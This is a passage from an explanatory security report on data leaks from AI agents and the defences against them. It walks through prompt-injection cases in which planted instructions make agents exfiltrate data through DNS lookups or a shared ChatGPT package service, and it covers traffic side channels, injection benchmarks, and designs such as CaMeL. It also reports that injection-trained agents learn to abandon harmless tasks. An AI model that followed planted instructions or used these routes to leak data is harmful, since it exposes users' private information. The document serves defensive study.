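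Unit 42 adds that customers often attached powerful roles because they trusted the word "sandbox", and that they would not have given the same permissions to code with open internet access. The company gives no figures for how common this was, but by its reasoning an inaccurate description can increase the damage from a leak as well as hide how data gets out.

An attacker still had to get code into the sandbox. In BeyondTrust's demonstration, an agent read a spreadsheet containing planted instructions and wrote the malicious code itself. The researchers then listed the storage in their test account and retrieved fake customer records and keys through DNS. A hijacked dependency could also have brought in code that leaked data the same way, since the interpreter came with more than 270 third-party packages.

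### A channel between ChatGPT accounts

On 8 September 2026, Check Point Research reported another way to get data out of ChatGPT's code containers. This one connected two customers' accounts inside OpenAI's systems, so the data could reach the attacker without crossing the internet.

The route existed because ChatGPT's containers needed to install software. Willison had noticed in January that a container without outbound access could still install packages through an internal OpenAI service, but he could find no documentation of this arrangement (Willison, 2026, *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*).

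Containers from different accounts could not contact each other, but they could all reach a shared package service. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, any container could attach a note to an item in that service, and any other container could read the note. Check Point compared this to a shared clipboard.

An attacker could use the notes to pass tasks to a victim's session and collect the results. According to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026), the victim first had to paste a malicious prompt, open a shared conversation that contained one or use a malicious custom GPT. After that, a single ordinary message from the victim led ChatGPT to carry out the hidden task as well as reply. Check Point demonstrated this with a victim who had connected Gmail to ChatGPT. The hidden task made ChatGPT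 fetch data from the victim's email and leave it where the attacker's session could read it.

The victim had little chance to notice the leak. *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (medianet, 2026) reports that the only sign was a label beside the answer, and that ChatGPT recorded this label after it had read the data.

OpenAI confirmed that it had retired the internal service involved. A DNS filter could not have prevented this leak, because the containers were using a service that OpenAI meant them to reach. OpenAI would have had to stop containers from writing to the package service, or give each account a separate copy.

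### Limiting which names a sandbox can look up

A resolver can refuse to look up any name that is not on an approved list, so an outsider's name server never receives the query. AWS sells such a filter, Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall, for customers' private networks.

Gebala tested the filter by running the same code with it off and then on. The private network had no internet connection, but with the filter off, the code could still resolve google.com because AWS's default resolver in such networks looks up outside names for it. With the filter on, the google.com lookup failed, while AWS's own names still resolved.

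| Setting, as tested on 26 April 2026 | Direct connections | Names the code could look up |
|---|---|---|
| Public mode | Anywhere | Any |
| Sandbox mode, after the fix | S3 only | AWS services |
| Private network without a DNS filter | Only AWS services the customer had connected | Any |
| Private network with an approved list | Only AWS services the customer had connected | AWS services |

This result limits AWS's earlier advice, because a customer who moved from sandbox mode to a private network without adding the filter would still have had the same leak. AWS mentioned the filter to Unit 42 and told BeyondTrust that private networks offer control over DNS. However, its automated compliance check tests only the network mode, so a private network with an unrestricted resolver would pass.

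Gebala tested one account in one region and did not set up a name server to receive data. The test shows which lookups the resolver answered, which is enough to compare the settings. Sonrai Security's *Global S3* also found that outside names no longer resolved in sandbox mode. It reports that only S3 names resolved, whereas Gebala could look up four AWS services.

An approved list works only if the filter enforces it. AWS's *Network architecture*, a sample design for agents, includes an observation mode that records lookups of unapproved names and an enforcement mode that blocks them. A company can use observation mode to find out which names its agents need before it starts blocking, but the filter will only record leaks during that period, not stop them.

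A blocklist of domains rarely interferes with legitimate work, but an attacker can register a new domain that isn't on it. AWS also sells rules that try to detect tunnelling from the DNS lookups themselves, but Gebala didn't test these rules.

HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* (2026), a guide for AgentCore users, recommends a DNS filter together with a firewall that checks which site each encrypted connection is for. The firewall is needed because the DNS filter can't stop a connection that needs no lookup, but the firewall alone would not stop a lookup from carrying data.

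Data can also leave through approved services, as in EchoLeak. Sonrai Security found that sandboxed code, even without a role, could use the permitted S3 service to exchange data with other organisations' buckets. This is intended behaviour, and AWS can't know which buckets each customer needs. Sonrai recommends a private network with a policy that permits only named buckets.

### Fewer permissions

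As with the tokens stolen at Mittwald, narrower permissions would limit what an attacker can take if other controls fail. An interpreter that needs one folder of sales figures should have a role that can read only that folder. Giving the interpreter and the other parts of AgentCore separate roles would also keep permissions added for one component from extending to another.

Gebala suggests narrower roles as the defence against leaks through S3. A narrower role would reduce the data within reach but would not stop the code from sending it out, because Sonrai found that the code could write to someone else's storage without a role. Narrower roles also do not protect data that the user gives the agent directly, such as the patient's file in the doctor demonstration, which required no cloud permissions.

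ChatGPT users can't change OpenAI's resolver, but they can decide which apps to connect. eSecurity Planet advises them to remove connections they don't need and choose the "Always ask" setting, which makes ChatGPT request approval before a connected app acts. A request to open Gmail during an unrelated conversation could alert the user. The setting would not protect text or files already in the conversation, which ChatGPT can use without calling an app.

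### Testing the isolation

AWS customers relied on a description that two research teams found to be wrong. Gebala's tests of all the network modes took about six hours and cost $0.08 in AWS charges, so many companies could afford to check the description themselves.

A test of a sandbox's isolation has to include observation from outside the sandbox, because a tester who saw only the failed connection in BeyondTrust's first trial would have concluded that the isolation worked.

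A passing test result can also go out of date. Someone who tested the AWS sandbox in early November 2025 might have found no DNS leak and kept relying on the sandbox after AWS withdrew the fix. Customers can't see such changes in a managed service, so they would need to repeat the test regularly and after any change to their own settings.

Testers can check only the routes they think of. A thorough test of DNS from one ChatGPT account would have missed the shared package service, because detecting that channel required a second account. Providers can find such routes more easily because they know which internal services their sandboxes can reach.

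## What encrypted traffic reveals about an agent's work

In the attacks on Copilot and on the code sandboxes, an attacker made the agent or its code send data out. An observer on the network can also learn something about an agent that nobody has hijacked, even if its traffic is encrypted. Encryption hides the content of each message but not its size, timing or direction. These form a side channel in the strict sense, because nobody is deliberately using them to send information.

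The observer has to be somewhere along the connection. It could be the user's internet provider, a government that monitors the provider, or someone on the same café Wi-Fi.

### Why the traffic has a rhythm

Most chatbots stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. The usual encryption adds a nearly constant number of bytes to each message. Suppose it adds 50 bytes, and the model answers "No refunds today" one word at a time. An observer who sees messages of 52, 57 and 55 bytes can work out that the words have 2, 7 and 5 letters. Many phrases fit that pattern, but a long answer narrows the possibilities. After researchers reconstructed likely answers from such sequences in 2024, Cloudflare began adding text of random length to each message from its AI service.

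Timing also reveals information, because models produce predictable text faster when the provider uses a shortcut called speculative decoding. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* quotes a study in which an observer used the resulting patterns to identify a user's prompt from a set of 50 with more than 75% accuracy.

Tool calls add longer pauses and larger bursts to an agent's encrypted traffic. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) recorded an agent that draws pictures as it streamed a text description, paused, and then transferred a large amount of data. A web search produced one burst during retrieval and another during the summary. Traffic from a conversation without tools was much more even.

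An agent on the user's own machine also contacts other services directly. When Claude Code searches the web, most of the traffic goes to the model provider, which carries out the search, but when Claude Code opens a particular page, the observer also sees a DNS lookup and a download from the site (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *ANT*).

### Whisper Leak

In *Whisper Leak* (November 2025), the Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or showed that an observer could often recognise the topic of a conversation with a language model from the sizes and arrival times of the encrypted replies. They chose one topic, the legality of money laundering, and had a language model write 100 versions of a question about it. They put each version to 28 commercial models up to 100 times, mixed these queries with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and recorded these measurements for the replies.

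They then trained three kinds of classifier to pick out the money-laundering conversations. The first, LightGBM, combines many small decision trees. The second, an LSTM, is a neural network that processes a sequence step by step. The third was a small language model adapted to take packet sizes and times as its vocabulary. They tested the classifiers on versions of the question that were not used in training.

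The researchers scored each classifier by its precision averaged over all levels of recall, a measure called AUPRC. A score of 100% means the classifier could find every target conversation without a false alarm. The best classifier scored at least 98% for 13 of the 28 models. (The paper reports in its text that 17 scored above 98%, but its results table does not support this.) Packet sizes usually revealed more than timing. For Mistral Large, sizes alone gave a score of 100%, while timing alone gave at most 64%. Amazon's Nova Lite was the hardest model to attack, with a best score of 71%.

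### False alarms when the topic is rare

Nearly half of the recorded conversations were about money laundering, a far larger share than there would be on a real network. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a case with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. The table shows the projected precision when the observer tries to catch 5%, 20% or 50% of the money laundering conversations.

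| Model and provider | AUPRC in the test | Precision at 5% recall | At 20% recall | At 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, OpenAI | 98.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o1-mini, OpenAI | 98.9% | 100% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic | 91.2% | 100% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o, Microsoft Azure | 90.1% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Google | 83.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

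As with the skill scanners, a good test result can be misleading when the target is rare. Suppose an observer of GPT-4o on Azure monitors a million unrelated conversations and 100 about money laundering. At 5% recall, the classifier catches 5 of the 100. At 1.1% precision, it also raises about 450 false alarms, a false-alarm rate of only 0.045%. In a balanced test with 100 conversations of each kind, the same classifier would still catch 5, but about 99% of its flags would be correct.

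For 17 of the 28 models, the projected precision was 100% even at 20% recall. This means only that the classifier raised no false alarms in the test, which was too small to rule them out on a large network. Even if it had judged all 11,716 unrelated conversations correctly, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.026%. Among a million conversations, that rate would produce roughly 260 false alarms alongside 20 correct flags, a precision of about 7%. The sharp drop for o1-mini also suggests that the test was too small, since a single false alarm among some 2,300 unrelated conversations would be enough to cause it.

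McDonald and Bar Or recommend reading these projections conservatively. They also point out that real observers could do better than their classifiers by collecting more training data or by watching several conversations from one user. The method could be useful even with low precision. A government looking for people to investigate might accept a list of 455 suspects out of a million, although 450 of them would have asked about something else.

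The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced defences in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to act, and several never replied. All the test results predate these fixes.

### Recognising an agent

Zhang and colleagues asked whether an observer could identify which agent a person was using, not just the topic of the conversation. They trained their system, AgentPrint, on traffic from 50 popular custom GPTs, each of which could do something beyond plain text, such as search the web, run code or call an outside service.

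AgentPrint divides each recording into 1,800 equal time slices and counts the packets and bytes travelling in each direction during each slice. A neural network learns which patterns belong to which agent. It identified the agent with an F1 score of 0.866. F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is high only if both are high.

That result assumes that the user chose one of the 50 agents and the observer could see all the browser's traffic, including connections to other websites. When the observer saw only the traffic between the user and OpenAI, and the user might have chosen an unknown agent, the score fell to 0.812. There were only 428 recordings of unknown agents, compared with 7,311 of the 50 known ones. More than 750,000 custom GPTs existed in October 2024, so an observer trying to detect one rarely used agent would face the same problem with false alarms as in Whisper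 Leak.

An agent's name can itself be sensitive, for instance if the agent helps people interpret medical symptoms. Zhang and colleagues also tried to infer users' occupations from the agents they used most. For 49 real participants, the correct one of 12 occupation groups was among the top three guesses 69.1% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. But the participants reported which agents they preferred, and the researchers did not intercept their traffic, so the result shows how much a list of someone's agents reveals if an observer can compile one.

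Inspecting a skill's files does not help against this risk, because an honest skill that works as intended produces the same kind of traffic pattern. *SkillWatermark* (2026) describes an exception, in which the author words a skill's instructions to make the traffic more revealing.

### Identifying models and tasks

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, September 2026) is a larger benchmark that used one method for several of these questions. It includes 60,000 conversations with 10 models, as well as 2,838 runs in which several agents worked together.

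| What the observer tried to infer | Best accuracy in the summary | Accuracy in the main tables | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 10 models answered | 97.7% | 95.7% | 10% |
| Which of 6 kinds of prompt the user sent | 76.7% | 67.4% | 16.7% |
| Which of 10 kinds of task a team of agents was doing | 90.7% | 85–86% | 10% |

The observer could identify the kind of task from just one agent's traffic 66.5% of the time when the agents communicated directly, and 78% of the time when a central planner coordinated them. The team's arrangement also affected its traffic. A classifier trained on one arrangement and tested on the other was right only 52% of the time, compared with 83% when it was trained and tested on the same one.

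Pouryousef and colleagues ran the models on their own server, although the title refers to cloud services. All the agents in the team experiments used the same small Llama model, and the researchers recorded the traffic inside the machine. A real connection would add delays and unrelated traffic, and the observer would have to work out where each task began and ended.

Results from working agent software are weaker. For ANT, Li and colleagues recorded 3,114 runs of agents that carried out office-style tasks, answered questions or attempted cyberattacks in isolated test environments. They wanted to know whether a company could audit its agents without reading private content. The best of 13 existing methods identified which of five types of work an agent was doing 72.7% of the time.

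All 13 methods were more than 90% accurate at separating harmful runs from harmless ones, but seven caught fewer than half of the harmful runs. Only 20 of the 209 test runs were harmful, so a method that called every run harmless would also have been 90% accurate. Several methods recognised attacks on websites, which generate distinctive traffic, but missed every case of an agent writing malicious code, which looks much like ordinary programming from outside.

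### Private information in an agent's choice of pages

A website can learn about an agent's user without access to the rest of the network. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, November 2026) reported that an agent's ordinary choices of links can reveal the user's private question. For example, if an agent researching children's illnesses chooses between pages on several subjects, the website can infer something about the user's question from the page the agent picks.

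Unlike the observer in Whisper Leak, this one has to place links where the agent will find them. The agent never sends private text to the site, but the researchers still recovered the main concepts of users' questions, with an average F1 score of 0.89 across four agents. Four existing defences, designed mainly to stop injected instructions or forbidden data transfers, changed the score by less than 0.03.

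Liang and colleagues propose that the agent download a fixed number of pages, chosen without using the user's private information, and then make its real choice from the local copies. This reduced the score to 0.39 and required no extra work from the model.

### Padding, batching and delay

Providers can reduce what encrypted traffic reveals. Padding adds random text to each message, which hides the length of the tokens. Batching sends several tokens together, which hides their individual lengths and the gaps between them. Providers can also insert dummy packets or delay messages at random.

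| Measure | Cost | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Slightly more data | AUPRC fell from 97.5% to 92.9% for GPT-4o mini on Azure |
| Batches of five tokens | Text appears in larger, later pieces | AUPRC fell from 98.2% to 94.8% for GPT-4o mini from OpenAI |
| Dummy packets | Two to three times as much traffic | AUPRC fell from 98.1% to 93.3% for GPT-4o mini from OpenAI |
| Random delay | An average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response | Attacker close to guessing, in a different attack |

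The first three results come from McDonald and Bar Or, who highlighted GPT-4o mini because it was unusually hard to protect. In their simulations, sending tokens in batches of five removed most of the risk for most other models. But the classifiers still scored 91.2% against Claude 3 Haiku, which already sent about six tokens at a time, so batching is not always enough.

A fall of four or five points can matter a great deal when the topic is rare. In the main test, GPT-4o mini on Azure scored 93.4% without padding, about the same as the padded version in the later experiment. At that score, its projected precision was only 2.3% at 10% recall. This supports the view in Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a post for general readers, that padding on Azure has weakened the attack enough that it is no longer a practical risk, though better classifiers could change that.

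Padding also depends on developers leaving it on. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, the company pads streamed messages by default, but developers can turn this off to save bandwidth if they trust the network.

The figures for random delay come from *Where the Savings Go* (2026), which examines a different observer, another customer of the same server. Some providers save time by reusing work they have already done on the same text. The other customer can measure the time saved and learn whether someone else recently sent that text. Hiding this difference required an average random delay 9 to 16 times as long as the time saved, and 38 times as long against a stronger attacker. The delays have to be this long because an attacker who takes many measurements can average out the randomness. Someone who overhears a conversation once can't do that,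 so the delay needed against a network observer may be different.

These measures protect agents less well than chatbots, because padding tokens does not hide a ten-second wait for a tool or the large file that follows it. Pouryousef and colleagues found that the pattern of bursts alone identified the model 94.2% of the time, and they conclude that a defence must reshape the traffic as a whole. A provider could send packets of equal size at a constant rate, but this would waste bandwidth and slow the agent down.

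Microsoft suggests that users avoid sensitive topics on untrusted networks, turn off streaming where possible and use a virtual private network (VPN), which sends all traffic through another company's server. A VPN stops anyone watching the café's Wi-Fi from seeing which service the user contacts, but Zhang and colleagues note that recognisable traffic patterns often remain. Canale and Soulis (2026) point out in *Detecting Shadow AI* that a model running on the user's own computer produces no outside traffic. The agent's own web requests would still be visible, though.

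### No known attacks

All these results come from researchers who generated the traffic themselves. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no indication that anyone had used Whisper Leak against real users, and Cloudflare had seen no malicious use of the earlier attack on token lengths. The absence of reports is weak evidence that no such attacks have happened, because someone who only records passing traffic sends nothing to the user or the provider and so leaves no entry in their logs.

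## Defences against injected instructions: trained resistance and restricted design

EchoLeak and many of the other attacks worked only because a model followed instructions planted by an attacker, whereas an eavesdropper on encrypted traffic doesn't need to fool the agent. Developers defend against planted instructions in two ways. They train the model, and the filters around it, to recognise and ignore them. They also assume that some will succeed, and design the agent so that a fooled model can do little harm.

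### Success rates against trained models

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, held a public competition in which entrants tried to hijack agents without the user noticing. It designed the contest with government AI institutes in the UK and the US and with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Entrants made more than 272,000 attempts and succeeded against every model.

Gray Swan has also built a benchmark of 1,804 attacks from its competitions, spread over 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, uses other tools or operates a computer through its screen. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, gives the results. A single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success. Among other companies' models, the most resistant was Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and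 most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

Anthropic switched off its special protections against prompt injection for this test, while the other companies' models ran with whatever safeguards their public services include, so extra safeguards can't explain Claude's lead. But nobody adapted the attacks to the model under test, and Anthropic warns that testing with known attacks can give a false sense of security.

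In adaptive tests, attackers who learn from their failures have defeated many published filters. The US standards agency NIST concluded from its own experiments that evaluations of agent hijacking need to be adaptive. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) describes an adaptive method drawn from a study of 14 models.

Gray Swan tested coding agents with an automated attacker called Shade. It trained Shade on 40 scenarios against older Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios against newer models. The last column of the table shows the results with Anthropic's probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

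| Model | Fixed attacks: chance of success within 15 attempts | Shade: successful attempts | Shade: scenarios broken within 200 attempts | Scenarios broken with probes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 resisted the fixed attacks best, but Opus 5 resisted Shade better. In coding scenarios, the fixed attacks had a 0.3% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts, while Shade succeeded in more than three-quarters of its scenarios. A low success rate for known attacks is therefore poor evidence of how well a model will withstand a persistent attacker.

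Claude Sonnet 5 did best against Shade, which succeeded in 7 of 40 scenarios without probes and 5 with them. When Sonnet 5 ran without extended reasoning, Shade succeeded in 4 scenarios before Anthropic turned the probes on and 7 after, so differences of a few scenarios may be due to chance.

Anthropic describes these conditions as deliberately generous to the attacker. Real attackers usually don't know how the victim has set up the agent, and they are more likely to be caught if they try repeatedly. But they can practise on their own accounts with the same public model before they contact a victim. Shade had trained only against older models, so an attacker who practised on the newest one might do better.

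Figures from other tests are harder to compare. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI published that score in October. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, about 3 in 100 succeeded, but OpenAI's attacks may have been easier or harder than Gray Swan's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks from PromptArmor, which sells security services, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

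### What repeated attempts add up to

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a success rate of 1%, that chance is about 63% for 100 attempts and about 95% for 300.

Real attempts are not independent. With probes on, 2.05% of Shade's attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. If attempts were independent, 200 per scenario at that rate would break about 39 of the 40 scenarios, but Shade broke only 18. About 4.6% of its attempts succeeded in those 18, and none succeeded in the other 22. An average rate doesn't show this difference, so developers need to find out which tasks are vulnerable.

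Attackers can also spread their attempts over many victims. Anthropic points out that someone can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. Even at a 0.1% success rate, the email would hijack about one agent, and the attacker may not care whose.

### When more training attacks don't help

Developers often make a model more resistant by collecting attacks that work against it and training it to ignore them. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined in *PIPETTE* whether a larger collection gives a better defence. They ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against two small models and retrained the models on each tool's successful attacks.

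The researchers then tested the retrained models on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent work such as handling email, making payments and booking travel. They used three attacks that were not used in training. One used fixed text, and the other two could revise their text about 250 times per task.

PISmith found 7,132 working attacks against the model Qwen3-4B, and RL-Hammer found 4,282. After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, the version trained on PISmith's larger collection did worse. The most successful of the three attacks hijacked it in 19 of the 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the version trained on RL-Hammer's collection.

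PISmith's collection also gave the weaker defence in two of the other three comparisons, but the gap in all three was only one or two tasks. Two of these comparisons used a Llama model for which the collections were nearly the same size (1,783 and 1,671 attacks). The claim that more attacks can produce a weaker defence therefore depends mostly on the one large gap. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) adds that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The rates would probably be lower on ordinary tasks.

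The researchers suspect that repetition caused the gap. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, such as pretending that the user's task is already complete, it can earn more rewards by rewording that trick. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure differences in wording rather than in technique. When the researchers sorted the attacks by technique, they found that later additions to both collections added little coverage of an unfamiliar set of attacks.

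PIPETTE rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques. Attackers who kept revising their text succeeded on 0% to 10% of the 40 tasks against models trained with PIPETTE. PIPETTE also uses a different method to retrain the model, so the greater variety of attacks may not account for all of the improvement.

Training can also make an agent less useful. Qwen3-4B completed 61.9% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks before training and 54.6% after reinforcement learning on RL-Hammer's attacks. The worst drop was in the Llama model, from 40.2% to 15.5%. The researchers suggest that agents learn to abandon a task when its content looks suspicious. This loss is avoidable, since the Qwen model trained with PIPETTE completed 65% of the harmless tasks.

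### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in 2025 as a defence that does not depend on the model recognising an attack. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two models. A quarantined model with no tools reads outside content, while the planning model that decides which tools to use never reads it.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how CaMeL adds labels and rules to this division. Maria's request to find Tom's email about lunch and put the date in her calendar would go through four steps:

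1. The planning model receives Maria's request and the descriptions of her tools, but none of her mail. It writes a short program that finds Tom's email, extracts the date and time, and creates a calendar entry.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the mail server. It stores Tom's email where the planning model can't read it, with labels that record where the text came from and who may read it.
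3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns a date and time. The interpreter keeps track of the fact that they came from Tom's email.
4. Before the interpreter creates the calendar entry, it runs a policy, a small function that a developer has written for the calendar tool. The policy examines the inputs and their labels, then allows or denies the call. Only Maria can see her calendar, so a sensible policy allows it.

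If Tom had hidden an instruction to forward Maria's mail, it might affect the quarantined model's output, but the program has no step that forwards mail. Tom could at most supply a wrong date. CaMeL can therefore handle the lunch appointment, whereas the simpler rule of reducing the agent's privileges to Tom's would have blocked it.

The labels matter when a plan includes an outgoing message. Suppose Maria asks the assistant to send Tom's lunch details to her colleague Ana. Maria supplied Ana's address, but the labels allow only Maria and Tom to read the email. A strict policy would block the message, even though Maria wanted to send it.

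An attacker may also try to change the data in a plan without changing its steps. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, an agent looks up Bob's email address in a chat channel and sends him the time of a meeting. Someone in the channel could supply a false address. A rule that recipients must never come from untrusted text would prevent this, but it would also block Bob's real address.

### What the restrictions cost

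Tallam and Miller (2025) report in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo tasks, but they give no figure for the same model without CaMeL. This is a weak source because they work for a security company and their citation for CaMeL is to a different paper.

The completion rate of another model without defences would be a poor substitute, because completion rates vary so much between models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured completion rates for undefended agents on AgentDojo of 88.7% with GPT-5.5, 75.3% with GPT-4.1 and 22.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

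They made a direct comparison on another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, in which a lead agent delegates professional tasks to four specialised agents. Giving every agent CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, so better models seem to cope better with the restrictions.

One reason is that the planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before anyone has seen that output. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of the output format to every tool. The plan can branch, but only for situations the planning model foresaw. If Maria asked her assistant to do whatever Tom's email requested, the planning model could not know which tools to include.

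The researchers tested the fixed plan without policies, so these figures don't include the further tasks that policies would block. Someone would also have to write the policies, and Tallam and Miller warn that a company with hundreds of tools could end up with duplicate and inconsistent rules. CaMeL also makes more calls to language models, which adds time and expense.

### Agents that give instructions to other agents

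CaMeL's protection can fail when one protected agent gives instructions to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own instance of CaMeL. One agent read a database of job applicants, a lead agent summarised the results, and a third sent the summary to a colleague.

The researchers had planted an instruction in the database. The first two agents treated it as data and kept to their plans. But the lead agent put the summary inside its request to the third agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as trusted. The third agent then added a step to its plan and sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

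The multi-CaMeL defence sends instructions and data separately. Its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains content derived from a tool's output, which it identifies by labels that stay attached to the data. To test the defence, its developers adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each model in each setup.

| Model | Successful attacks without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
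|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The undefended GPT-5.5 also scored 0.0%, so these attacks were too weak to show whether the model needed the protection. Flash Lite's low rate may partly reflect limited ability, since it completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks. The best evidence for multi-CaMeL is that every attack that got past the individual CaMeL agents used the route that multi-CaMeL closes. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered task completion by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

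CaMeL checks each call just before it happens, so an agent may do hours of work before a policy stops it. Nikolaou and colleagues extend it with CaMeLoT, which checks the whole plan before any tool runs. CaMeLoT maps the paths the plan's program could take and searches for one that breaks a rule, for example by cutting a computer off from the network before the security team approves it. The planning model can then use that path to correct the plan. CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans, because its map can include paths that the program would never take.

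The evaluations of both successors used benchmarks and test workflows, so they don't show how much policy-writing a company's everyday work would require.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A simpler form of restricted design limits which capabilities an agent can combine. In 2025, Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can plant instructions in the content that lead the agent to send the private data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack.

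Meta published a similar guideline that year, the "Agents Rule of Two". An agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can communicate externally or change things. If a task requires all three, the agent should be supervised by a person or another reliable check.

An email assistant has two of these properties as soon as it opens a mailbox, which contains both private data and messages from strangers. Under Meta's rule, it could summarise the mail unsupervised but would need approval to send a reply. A travel assistant that reads websites and makes bookings could work unsupervised only if it had no access to private files or sensitive accounts.

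Developers can apply such a rule without labels or a special interpreter, and it still holds when an attacker words an injection in a new way. But they have to recognise every way an agent can communicate, including less obvious ones such as Copilot's images and the sandboxes' name lookups. Lists of approved addresses can narrow these routes, though EchoLeak exposed gaps in them.

The rule also treats very different actions alike. It would require supervision both for an email confirming lunch and for one forwarding the whole inbox, whereas CaMeL can use its labels to distinguish them. An agent with only two of the properties can still do damage, for instance by filling a public forum with spam after reading a malicious web page.

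### Asking the user

User approval works best when the request shows the harmful part of an action and the user can recognise it. Maria would probably refuse to send her mailbox to an address she had never seen. But approval could not have stopped postmark-mcp or EchoLeak, because neither theft was visible in a tool call.

Frequent permission requests cause approval fatigue. If an agent asks for permission 50 times a day and one request in 10,000 is harmful, the user would see a harmful request about once every 200 days. By then, the user would have approved thousands of harmless requests and might click "approve" out of habit.

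Tallam and Miller propose that agents ask users for approval less often. An agent could read ordinary data without asking, request a quick confirmation for some changes within the user's own files, and require stronger approval for payments, outgoing email and anything irreversible. The proposal is untested, and it wouldn't prevent a leak through an action that developers had wrongly classed as read-only, such as loading an image. CaMeL's labels could reduce requests further, because the agent would need to ask only when the data in a call violated a policy.

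Anthropic has handed many of these decisions to software. In Claude Code's auto mode, now the default, probes check incoming content and a classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous, so an attack has to get past both. The classifier avoids the fatigue that affects human reviewers, but it is another trained filter that an attacker can try to fool.

User approval can still limit the damage when another safeguard fails. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that let other browser extensions make Claude for Chrome read a user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold Security, which found the flaw, rated it high severity by default but critical for users who had switched on "Act without asking", because the agent then read the data silently.

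### A guarantee or a more useful agent

The main objection to trained resistance is that it offers no guarantee, since a model that resisted past attacks may follow a new one. Its defenders can reply that attack success rates are falling, that several filters together are harder to beat, and that the agent can still change its plans. These arguments are strong for agents whose mistakes are easy to reverse, but weaker for an agent that can move money, since a 1% failure rate gives an attacker about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

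Restricted design gives a stronger assurance, but only if the interpreter works correctly, the labels are accurate and the policies forbid the right things. People may also abandon a system that blocks too much useful work, or write loose policies to make it usable. Stronger models lose less usefulness under these restrictions, which partly addresses this problem. Trained resistance can also reduce usefulness, as He and colleagues' Llama model showed.

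Developers can combine trained resistance with restricted design. A well-trained quarantined model would be less likely to return a false date from a malicious email, and CaMeL's fixed plan would limit the harm if it did.

### What neither strategy covers

CaMeL treats tool descriptions and the user's request as trusted. If a user pastes in a malicious prompt, as in the ChatGPT sandbox attack, the planning model receives it as a legitimate request. A poisoned tool description also reaches the planning model directly. CaMeL's separation does not protect against either attack, though trained resistance may help, so users still need to check where their prompts and tools come from.

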